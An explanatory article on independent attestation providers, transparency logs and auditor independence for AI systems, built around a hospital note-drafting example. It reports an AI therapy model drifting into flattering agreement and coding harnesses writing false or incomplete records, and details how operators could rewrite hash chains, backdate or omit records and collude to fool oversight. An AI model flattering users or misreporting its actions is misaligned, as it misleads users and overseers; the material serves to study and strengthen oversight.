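# Independent attestation providers and public transparency logs for AI systems

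## What an independent attestation provider is

An independent attestation provider is an organisation that checks evidence of what an AI system did, signs a statement of what it checked, and publishes an entry for that statement in a log that outsiders can inspect. It is separate from the organisation that runs the system. The name comes from *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (OVERT, 2026), an open standard for records that show whether an AI system's controls ran. The role borrows from outside bodies that certify products, computer chips that sign a description of the software they are running, and the public logs that have recorded website certificates since the 2010s.

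### The hospital example

A hypothetical hospital runs an AI service that drafts clinical notes from recordings of consultations and passes each draft through a safety filter before the doctor sees it. Some weeks after one consultation, a pharmacist finds a badly wrong dose in the note, and by then the patient has come to harm. The patient's lawyer asks whether the filter ran on the day the note was drafted.

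The hospital is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the AI system and answers for its behaviour. For each draft, its software writes a *decision record*, a small signed file about one action or control decision. *OVERT 1.1 · Public Standard* (2026), from Glacis, the company that wrote the first draft of OVERT, includes a specimen record for such a note-drafting service, filled with demonstration data. The specimen lists the time, the model, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of rules the filter evaluated (14), the number triggered (none), and the filter's verdict ("allow"). The text of the consultation and the note stays with the hospital.

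If the process ended there, the lawyer would have only the hospital's word. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares records of this kind to an aircraft crew's logbook, which may be honest and careful but rests on the crew's own account. A flight recorder is stronger evidence because parties outside the airline seal and open it.

The hospital sends its record to the *attestation provider*, which checks it and adds a *countersignature*. The provider then submits the record to a *transparency log*, an append-only list built so that outsiders can detect altered or removed entries. The log returns a *log receipt*, a signed proof that it has registered the entry. At intervals it also signs a *checkpoint*, a short summary of all its entries so far, computed with a structure called a Merkle tree.

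The log's operator could still cheat by showing the lawyer one history and the hospital another, which is called a *split view*. To guard against this, a *witness*, a party independent of the log, signs a checkpoint only after checking that it extends the previous one. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets a reader of the log require signatures from several witnesses before trusting any proof the log supplies. (Glacis' specimen labels the provider's countersignature a "witness signature", which could lead readers to confuse the provider with a witness.) A witness checks only that the log's history is consistent, while a *monitor* reads the entries and looks for ones that should not be there, such as an entry in the provider's name that the provider never made.

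The hospital may also make a broader claim, for instance that every draft passes through the filter. An *assessor* examines whether such a claim is justified, while the attestation provider deals with records one at a time. The *relying party* is anyone who acts on an attestation, in this case the lawyer and later perhaps a court or the hospital's insurer.

| Role | What it holds | What it signs |
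|---|---|---|
| Operator | Recordings, drafts, the filter, its decision records | Each decision record |
| Attestation provider | The records and fingerprints that the operator sends | The countersignature |
| Log | Every entry, in order | Log receipts and checkpoints |
| Witness | The last checkpoint it saw from the log | Checkpoints that extend the last one |
| Monitor | A copy of the entries it has read | Nothing |
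| Assessor | The operator's claim and the evidence for it | A report on the whole claim |
| Relying party | Public keys of the provider, the log and the witnesses | Nothing |

The lawyer has good reason to check the record on a computer that the hospital does not control. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), which describes a vendor's own system, argues that any other arrangement relies on the party under suspicion for the answer. Its solution is an evidence package that a customer can export and verify with an independent tool.

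### What a hash and a signature prove

The fingerprints in the decision record are *cryptographic hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The lawyer can compute the hash of the draft that the hospital hands over and compare it with the hash in the record. A match shows that the draft is exactly the text the record refers to, but not who wrote it, when they wrote it or whether any of it is true. If the doctor corrected even a comma before filing the note, the filed version will not match, so the hospital needs to have kept the draft.

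A hash alone does not protect against a forger who replaces both the draft and its hash, but a *digital signature* does. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string from the record, and anyone can check that string against the record and the public key. If the check succeeds, someone who had the private key signed exactly these bytes.

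A valid signature shows only that someone with the provider's key made it, so a thief who has the key can produce signatures that pass every test. Even a genuine signature doesn't show that the signer was right. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) acknowledges that under his own scheme, software can check that a source signed a fact, but not that the fact is true. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that a signature can fail because it has expired, even if the thing it covers is still valid. They add that a signature can still pass after people have found the signed information unreliable.

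Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested how well these tools catch tampering. They ran an AI agent's safety filter in an isolated part of a processor that signs a statement about the code it runs. The hash failed to match all 100 times they altered the agent's answer, and the signature check failed all 100 times they changed one byte of the signed statement. The tests also detected all ten changes they made to the filter's code.

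The filter itself, Llama Guard 3, did much worse. This model sorts text into safe and unsafe, and it caught 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, while about four in ten of the examples it flagged were safe. So the lawyer could receive flawless proof that a filter ran on the day in question even if the filter missed the dose. Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

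*SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) is an early IETF draft, not a standard. The draft states that a signed record of an AI agent's action does not establish that the agent acted correctly or safely, that the recorded inputs were true or complete, that a named person approved the action beforehand, or that the action had any effect in the physical world.

How much the countersignature adds depends on what the provider could see. If the hospital sends only the finished record, the provider can confirm that the record is well formed, arrived on a certain date and follows the previous one in sequence. The statement that 14 rules ran would still be the hospital's own, and to vouch for it the provider needs evidence from the system that ran them.

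### Three meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" has acquired separate meanings in several fields, and Birkholz and colleagues advise authors to qualify the term for their audience. Three uses are relevant here.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines attestation as the issue of "a statement, based on a decision, that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". A requirement can be any stated need or expectation, such as one in a law, a standard or a technical specification. The decision follows a review of the evidence, and the statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

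ISO/IEC sort assessments by who performs them:

- In a **first-party** assessment the hospital examines its own filter. It remains first-party if the hospital brings in an outside consultant who works under its control.
- A **second-party** assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing under examination. Purchasers and consumer organisations are the obvious cases, but ISO/IEC also list regulators who enforce laws that protect consumers.
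- A **third-party** assessment comes from someone who is independent of whoever provides the thing and who has no user's interest in it.

A first-party attestation is called a "declaration" and a third-party attestation is called a "certification". An independent attestation provider has to meet the third-party test, and the consultant's case shows that a separate company name is not enough. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and separately define impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A provider could well be independent without being impartial.

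Chip makers and security engineers use "attestation" for something narrower. In *remote attestation*, hardware signs a measurement of the software it runs, so that a distant party can check which software that is. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334. Its terms can confuse newcomers because the "Attester" is the machine being examined. The party that examines the evidence is the "Verifier", or more plainly, the appraiser. In the document's passport comparison, the citizen is the Attester, the passport office is the Verifier, and the border officer is the relying party. In the hospital example, the server that runs the filter would be the Attester, and the attestation provider would be the Verifier if it examined that server's evidence.

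TRACE, a newer specification for hardware-backed records of AI agents, also takes its role names from RFC 9334, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. The phrase "attestation provider" is also ambiguous. C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for tracing where images and other media come from, uses it for an entity that generates claims about the security of a device or program, and this entity can be inside the device itself.

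Software developers use "attestation" in a third sense. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the software build process, defines a software attestation as an authenticated statement about a piece of software, and warns against confusing it with remote attestation. Such a statement describes the software as a product, before anyone runs it, and might record who built the hospital's filter and from which source code.

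The attestation provider's statement concerns something that happened. Glacis' *AI attestation, explained* treats records of a deployed system's behaviour as a separate class from hardware and software attestation. The provider can still draw on both, since hardware evidence can help establish which filter was loaded, and software attestation where that filter came from. ISO/IEC's vocabulary also covers these records, because "verification" can confirm a claim about events that have already occurred, while "validation" can confirm a claim about an intended future use.

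An automated provider that countersigns every record it receives does not decide whether any requirement has been met, so its signature does not seem to be an attestation in the ISO/IEC sense. This problem does not arise if the provider tests each record against published criteria and refuses to sign those that fail.

### Single events and periodic audits

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements fixed in advance. An audit can cover a product or a company's management system. An auditor who visits the hospital in March might read its procedures, interview staff and test a sample of drafts, and conclude that the hospital keeps its filter switched on. That conclusion is weak evidence that the filter was on during a particular afternoon in June. ISO/IEC addresses this with "surveillance",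 which means repeating the assessment at intervals so that the original statement stays valid, but even frequent visits leave most drafts unexamined.

Event attestation has the opposite strengths. The lawyer can use it to learn about that afternoon's draft, but no number of countersigned records would show whether the 14 rules were sensible for a hospital, or whether some drafts bypassed the recording software. The assessor has to look into those questions.

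A single event can also require several kinds of evidence. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about individual AI decisions, separates evidence of the decision, the control that followed from it, the execution, and the observed effect, so that proof of one cannot be mistaken for proof of another. In the hospital, the filter's "allow" is evidence of a decision. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the software then filed the draft and whether a nurse gave the dose.

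Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal requires attestation before an AI system acts, whereas most of these proposals produce a record for someone to read afterwards. He has published a proof-of-concept implementation. In one of his examples, an AI agent tells a central hub that it wants to prescribe a controlled drug, and the hub issues a random identifier for the request. The agent must collect signed statements from three sources: the patient-record system, a service that checks drug interactions, and the register of licences to prescribe such drugs. Each source signs its finding together with the identifier and an expiry time, so that the agent can neither forge a clearance nor reuse an old one. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule and logs the result. It refuses the prescription if a statement is missing.

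This comes closer to preventing harm than a record that a lawyer reads months later, but it slows every request, and Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that it may be disproportionate for routine work. A licence can also lapse between the check and the prescription, because the expiry time limits that interval but doesn't eliminate it. The scheme covers only actions marked as high-risk, and he leaves that choice to the organisation deploying the agent.

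## Why the operator's own records are not enough

Suppose the hospital shares its decision records with nobody. Its own software writes them, its own database stores them and its own key signs them. When the lawyer asks in August about a draft from June, the hospital exports a file, and every hash and signature in it passes. That result is worth little, because an operator that holds both the database and the signing key can:

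- rewrite a record and sign the new version, so that "filter off" becomes "filter ran";
- delete a record, or everything after a certain date;
- backdate a record, by writing an entry in August and giving it a time in June;
- leave an event out, so that no record of it ever exists;
- write a false record to begin with, perhaps one that blames the wrong model or the wrong employee;
- show different copies of the log to different people.

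In *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, Kamimura (2026) sorts most of this conduct into four threats: falsifying past records, omitting unfavourable ones, misattributing actions and manipulating timestamps. Kamimura adds that an auditor cannot tell a quiet week from one whose entries somebody deleted.

Some vendors acknowledge this weakness in their own products. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a system that keeps its signing key in a service that never exports it, but an operator who can request signatures from that service doesn't need to export the key. The paper acknowledges that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite past records, and that only someone who held an earlier export of the records would have evidence of the change.

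### A three-record hash chain

The usual defence is a *hash chain*, in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. (The specimen from Glacis has "genesis" in place of that hash because it is the first in its chain.) For example, the hospital has three records from one morning. The filter ran at 9:02, was off at 9:14, when the software drafted the note with the wrong dose, and ran again at 9:31. The two-character hashes below are invented; real ones are typically 64 characters long.

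| | Record 1 (9:02) | Record 2 (9:14) | Record 3 (9:31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Filter ran"; own hash 7a | "Filter off"; previous hash 7a; own hash c4 | "Filter ran"; previous hash c4; own hash 1e |
| Hospital edits record 2 | Unchanged | "Filter ran"; previous hash 7a; own hash d9 | "Filter ran"; previous hash c4; own hash 1e |
| Hospital rebuilds the chain | Unchanged | "Filter ran"; previous hash 7a; own hash d9 | "Filter ran"; previous hash d9; own hash 5b |

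After the edit, record 3 still refers to c4, a hash that no record has any more, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break. To repair it, the hospital writes record 2's new hash, d9, into record 3, computes record 3's new hash, 5b, and signs both records again. A computer can do the same for a million records. The resulting chain is valid, and the lawyer cannot tell it from one that was never edited.

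Only a hash that someone else already holds can expose the rebuild. If an outside party received 1e at 9:32, it can show that the hospital's chain now ends in a different hash. If it received only 7a, at 9:03, the rebuilt chain still matches that hash, because record 1 never changed. If the hospital rebuilds the chain at 9:40 and sends out its first hash at 10:00, the outside party will hold only a hash of the false version.

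*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with such an outside copy. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, also warns about deletion. If the hospital deletes record 3, the remaining two records still form a valid chain, so the outside party needs to keep the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

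Test results for chained logs can overstate how well they protect against tampering by the operator. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a checker caught all 500 attacks on logs of ten entries. The attacks included editing a field, removing an entry, swapping two entries, and forging one entry while patching the next to match. But each hash depended on a secret key that the simulated attacker did not have, whereas the hospital has the key to its own log.

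### Records that are false or missing from the start

Even if nobody has rebuilt a hash chain, it preserves only what the operator's software wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Hearsay* (2026) with aider, a coding assistant. Aider is a *harness*, a program that runs an AI model, calls tools on its behalf and records what happened. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made aider write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model never produced.

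This can happen without any intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, another coding harness, without modifying it. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the saved records looked complete.

A review of the code of 16 agent frameworks found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models made these judgements, although a second vendor's model agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

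Careful reading is a poor substitute for an outside record because readers miss many alterations. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. People did worse: by majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that stronger seals cannot solve the problem of missing records. The hospital's log for June would be identical whether every draft passed through the filter or one draft skipped it and the software left no record of that draft. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Confirming the hospital's claim that every draft was filtered would be wrong in the second case, and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Sending checkpoints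 to an outsider doesn't help, because the missing draft changes neither the log nor its checkpoints.

Zhao's position is stronger than Kamimura's more hopeful view that Merkle proofs and sequence numbers together can establish that a log is complete. A Merkle proof can show that nothing has been removed from the log since an earlier checkpoint, but not that every event was recorded. Sequence numbers reveal a gap only if the software numbered the event before someone dropped it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

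A second record kept by someone else does help. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an AI agent's signed log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and the auditor now knows to ask which. Zhao also points out that refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One proven case of an unfiltered draft refutes the claim that "every draft passes through the filter", but supporting that claim requires a record that would have shown any unfiltered draft.

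Dai and colleagues tested the idea by logging all traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness. When they compared this log with the harness's own records, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They had finalized the rules before those records existed. However, the runs were short coding tasks, and the researchers kept the second log themselves. If the hospital's IT department kept it, the hospital could alter both sets of records.

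### Moving the key, the clock and the storage

An attestation provider can put three things outside the hospital's control: the key that makes the countersignature, the clock that dates it, and a stored copy of the record. The table shows how this affects each deception.

| Deception | What the move prevents | What it only makes detectable | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A forged countersignature on the new version | Changes to the hospital's copy, by comparison with the provider's | Changes made before the provider receives the record |
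| Deleting | Loss of the provider's copy | Deletion of the hospital's copy | Loss of the draft itself, of which the provider has only a hash |
| Backdating | A countersignature with an earlier date | A long gap between the hospital's time and the provider's | A false time that falls within the usual delay |
| Leaving out | Nothing | A missing number, if the software had already assigned it | An event that never had a record |
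| Recording falsely | Nothing | A conflict with someone else's record, if one exists | The false statement, which the provider may countersign |
| Showing different copies | Nothing | A difference from the provider's copy, for readers who consult it | A provider or log that itself shows different copies |

The provider needs to sign, store and date the records. If it only signs whatever arrives and keeps no copies, the hospital can submit a rewritten record as though it were new. A provider that also stores and dates records will notice a second record with the same number and a later time.

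The provider's clock alone shows only that a record existed by a certain moment. To show that the record is not older than it appears, the hospital's software has to include something it could not have known earlier. Glacis' *Attestation Service* describes an earlier version of the company's system, which uses tokens for this purpose that are valid for one hour by default. The service rejects records from an hour that has already ended, so the hospital could not submit an entry in August and pass it off as one from June.

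Storing a hash with an outside provider also does little for a lawyer who needs the text of the note, because nobody can recover the note from its hash. If the hospital destroys the draft, the provider can prove that the draft existed but not what it contained. *NovaFabric* (2026) relies on several witnesses to guard against split views.

### When two organisations act as one

All of this assumes that the hospital cannot access the provider's systems. The simplest way around that is collusion, since a cooperating provider can countersign a new version, give it the old date and discard the original. Kamimura proposes publishing the log's checkpoints at intervals in places that neither party controls, such as a public blockchain or a timestamping service. The two then cannot rewrite anything from before the last publication without leaving a mismatch. With daily publication, they still have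 up to a day to alter a record, and they can still agree on a false one at the outset.

Shared administrators create a similar weakness without any agreement between the organisations. The hospital and the provider might have separate keys and offices but hire the same contractor to manage their cloud accounts. One of the contractor's employees, or a thief with that employee's password, could then change both copies. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that if the same people administer an append-only log and the system it records, readers still have to trust the operator.

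In Glacis' earlier design, one service issued the hourly tokens and another checked records and added them to the log. Glacis ran both on Cloudflare, a cloud company. This arrangement would give an outside customer such as the hospital some separation, but the two services could hardly act as checks on each other.

Common ownership is harder to see from the technical records. If one parent company owns both the hospital and the provider, its managers can instruct both, even if the two use separate keys and servers. To check whether the separation is real, a lawyer could ask who could change both copies alone.

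### OVERT's roles and levels

OVERT is an attempt to write these distinctions into a standard. Glacis' chief executive recounts its history in *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI* (Braidwood, 2026). He had built a therapy app whose AI model grew steadily more agreeable in long conversations and stopped challenging distorted thinking. He did not release the app because he could not prove it was safe at the 47th turn of a conversation.

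Glacis published version 1.0 on 25 March 2026 and version 1.1 on 11 June. Version 1.1 moves the comparisons with other frameworks and regulations into a companion volume. It also adds rules for retrieving evidence locally, sending attestations between organisations over the web, and letting auditors' software find the evidence automatically.

Glacis' *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence* separates four roles: the standard, the software that applies the controls, the attestation provider, and the assessor. Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* describes four levels and calls the component that signs and chains the records a "notary".

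- Level 1 is self-attestation. The operator declares which controls it has.
- Level 2 requires the controls to be running. Signed records are optional.
- Level 3 requires a signed, chained record of every governed decision, but the operator controls the notary.
- Level 4 requires a notary outside the operator's control and an assessor who is also independent of the operator.

At level 3, the hospital could still rebuild its chain unless someone outside the hospital already had a copy. Glacis describes level 4 as the level regulators and insurers can rely on. Level 4 requires both the notary and the assessor to be independent of the operator, but its summary does not require them to be independent of each other.

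One of OVERT's design principles is "Self-attestation is not compliant", which seems to conflict with its level 1, which consists of self-attestation. The most charitable reading is that level 1 is a starting point and only level 4 counts as compliance. Glacis itself says that level 1 is useful internally but that outsiders cannot check it. Under this reading, level 3 would also fail the principle, because an operator that signs with its own notary is still vouching for itself. An insurer therefore learns very little from the phrase "OVERT-conformant" without knowing the level.

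The definition of level 4 has also shifted, at least in Glacis' descriptions. Braidwood's launch post called it "hardware-rooted", while the later documentation defines it by who runs the notary and who assesses the claim. These are different properties, because a hospital could own a machine with excellent security hardware and still control everything the machine signs.

### Glacis' interests in the standard

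Glacis has a commercial stake in OVERT. According to its *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026), Glacis has filed three provisional US patent applications on methods related to the standard, one in November 2025 and two on 19 March 2026, six days before publication. The applications cover combinations of methods, including one for deriving signals that insurers could use to price risk. The underlying hashes and signatures remain free for anyone to use.

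In the same policy, Glacis irrevocably promises not to assert patent claims against any implementation that conforms to OVERT, including a competitor's. The promise covers versions of the standard published by Glacis or a successor. Developers who depart from those versions lose this protection, and Glacis advises them to do their own patent check. This gives whoever controls the text of the standard some power over competing designs. Glacis states that no company has unilateral control over the registry or the conformance criteria, although contributors send their patent disclosures to a Glacis address.

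Glacis also sells software in the field that the standard defines. It describes its healthcare range as a tool that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, a tool that enforces controls, and a notary that signs the results. Glacis calls the enforcement and notary software its "commercial core" and shows the source code only under a non-disclosure agreement. Customers can already check a record offline with a Glacis package, but a vendor-neutral checking tool was still under construction when Glacis wrote *Verify an OVERT proof*.

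Suppose the hospital bought its filter from Glacis and Glacis also ran the notary from outside the hospital. The notary would be independent of the operator, but Glacis would be attesting to the performance of its own product.

Glacis is the only vendor known to have built to OVERT. As of June 2026, it placed its own product at level 3 because the product has a single notary under the operator's control. Glacis' *Runtime Evidence* likewise describes a layer that runs inside the customer's environment and produces the records there. Level 4 would make the evidence independent, but nobody appears to have announced a level 4 deployment since then or published an independent assessment of the standard.

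### Several attesters instead of one

A single provider knows only what reaches it, and a lawyer who relies on that provider has no other source to check it against. Salfeld-Nebgen's prescription scheme spreads that reliance across several attesters, one for each precondition. He applies the same scheme to software releases: the testing system attests that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, the review system attests that two people approved the change, and the security scanner attests that no critical or high-severity flaws remain. The hub that makes the decision cannot produce these statements itself.

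Salfeld-Nebgen traces the idea to *separation of duty*, a principle that Clark and Wilson formalised for computer security. Accounts departments apply it by having one employee approve a payment and another make it. A dishonest employee then needs the other's help, and the principle offers no protection if the two collude.

Splitting the work this way limits the damage one bad attester can do, but no attester checks another's findings. If the licence register is wrong about a doctor's licence, the service that checks drug interactions won't detect the error. An operator who fails only one precondition therefore has to corrupt only one attester. Guarding against this would require two attesters to check the same fact, which would add cost and delay.

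The approach can also work after the event. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service that receives an AI agent's action sign the record of it, with a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. For the hospital, one such service could be the company that supplies its AI model. Dai and colleagues found that a model provider's stored copies of every call matched their own outside log exactly, which suggests that suppliers already have the data. If the supplier attested to 400 drafts in June and the hospital could produce only 397 decision records, the lawyer would know that some were missing. The supplier's count would not show whether the filter ran, because that happens on the hospital's own servers.

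## Ownership, payment and the provider's incentives

Suppose the hospital hires a provider on a one-year contract. The provider has its own keys, clock and servers, and shares no administrators or owners with the hospital. In May the provider starts refusing to countersign some records because they lack evidence that the filter ran. A hospital manager complains that the refusals will alarm the insurer, and mentions that a rival provider accepts records without that evidence.

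The provider now has a reason to relax its rule before the contract comes up for renewal, even though nobody has tampered with its keys. It could describe the change as a routine update, and every signature it made afterwards would be valid. Separate keys stop the hospital from signing in the provider's name, but they don't affect what the provider is willing to sign.

### Six parts of independence

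A provider can be independent of the hospital in some ways and dependent in others.

| Part | What would compromise it |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The hospital's parent company holds shares in the provider |
| Choice of provider | The hospital picks the provider and can dismiss it |
| Payment | The hospital supplies a large share of the provider's income |
| Side business | The provider also sells the hospital software or advice |
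| Staff movement | The provider's engineers hope for jobs at the hospital, or recently left them |
| Freedom to publish | The contract lets the hospital block or delay a report of refusals |

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, sorts these bodies into three types by independence. A Type A body is independent of the parties involved, and neither it nor its staff may design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the things it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit within an organisation and inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body also has ties to the design, supply or use of the things it inspects, but it may work for outside customers if it keeps inspection separate from its other activities.

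An audit team on the hospital's staff would resemble type B. A company that sold the hospital its filter and attested to the filter's performance, as Glacis could, would resemble type C. The provider in the example would resemble type A, even though the hospital chose it, pays it and can drop it. The standard requires inspection bodies to resist commercial pressure, but a body's type doesn't depend on who pays its fee.

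### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of how auditors are chosen and paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying only about 24,000 (roughly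 $480 at the time) per audit. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers randomly divided 633 candidate plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, which left 233 plants in a reformed system and 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
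- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

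The researchers also ran back-checks at some plants in the old system to see how honest the auditors there were. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but back-checks found that 59% were over it. Auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

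The reform cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for smoke particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. This result is less certain than the one on false reporting, because it depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

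The plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, probably because the regulator treated them more severely. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

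### What the experiment can credit

Each plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the randomized experiment shows that the package worked but not which parts were responsible. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the money without doing better audits, and central payment would do little if plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

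Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the reformed plants, which makes it unlikely that the reform had merely attracted more honest firms. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the bonus was not randomised, so this inference assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

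The reform also did nothing to get missing reports filed. Each year, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. Even an honest attestation provider would face the same problem if a hospital's software left no record of an unfiltered draft.

### Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies

Most of the Gujarat auditors were obscure firms, but even a famous firm's reputation can fail to protect the public. Arthur Andersen was among the world's largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. This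 one case doesn't show how often consulting fees distort audits, or whether Andersen would have acted differently without them.

Research on credit-rating agencies is more useful because it makes comparisons. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that judged complex bundles of debt at the same agency. The team that monitored existing deals was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Other differences between the agencies would not easily explain that pattern.

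### When software does the checking

An auditor in Gujarat could report any number, and only a second visit would expose a false one. An attestation provider that publishes its rules and applies them with software has much less freedom to misreport, because anyone with the same record, evidence and rules can repeat the check and see whether the provider should have signed.

The provider still has to decide what evidence a record needs, how many late records to tolerate, what to do during an outage, and whether to investigate a filter that has not triggered a rule in six months. A hospital that can choose among providers can pick the one with the easiest rules, without asking anyone to lie. The lesson from Gujarat therefore probably applies more to how a provider sets its rules than to its individual signatures.

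Low prices are a warning sign here too. If the hospital pays the provider less per record than examining evidence from the filter's server costs, the provider is probably checking only that the file is well formed.

Back-checks are harder to copy. Repeating the provider's check on the same record would be easy, but would show only that the provider had followed its own rules. The Gujarat back-checkers took fresh samples at the plant, and the equivalent would be inspecting the hospital's servers. A cheaper test would be for a regulator to send the provider some deliberately defective records and count how many it refused. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman for a similar test, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

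No experimental evidence supports any of this for attestation providers, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other sectors.

### Safeguards for AI auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules for auditors of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These auditors do the work of an assessor, but the rules cover most of the pressures on an attestation provider:

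- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit discloses theirs.
- The fee does not depend on the findings, and no single client supplies a large share of the auditor's revenue.
- Audit firms keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.
- People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor.
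- An oversight body inspects the auditors' work and can withdraw their credentials.

A limit on the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client is hard to meet in a small industry. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but an auditor with four clients paying equal fees gets 25% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. An attestation provider with 200 hospitals as customers would have less trouble meeting it, unless one chain owned a third of the hospitals.

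Expertise is scarce as well. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialist organisations that assess frontier AI, and many experts in the field hold shares in AI companies. It suggests that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can see and how much deception the auditor could detect. OVERT uses the same abbreviation for its own levels, but those describe who signs the records.

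| Audit assurance level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring tools or collusion between several parties |
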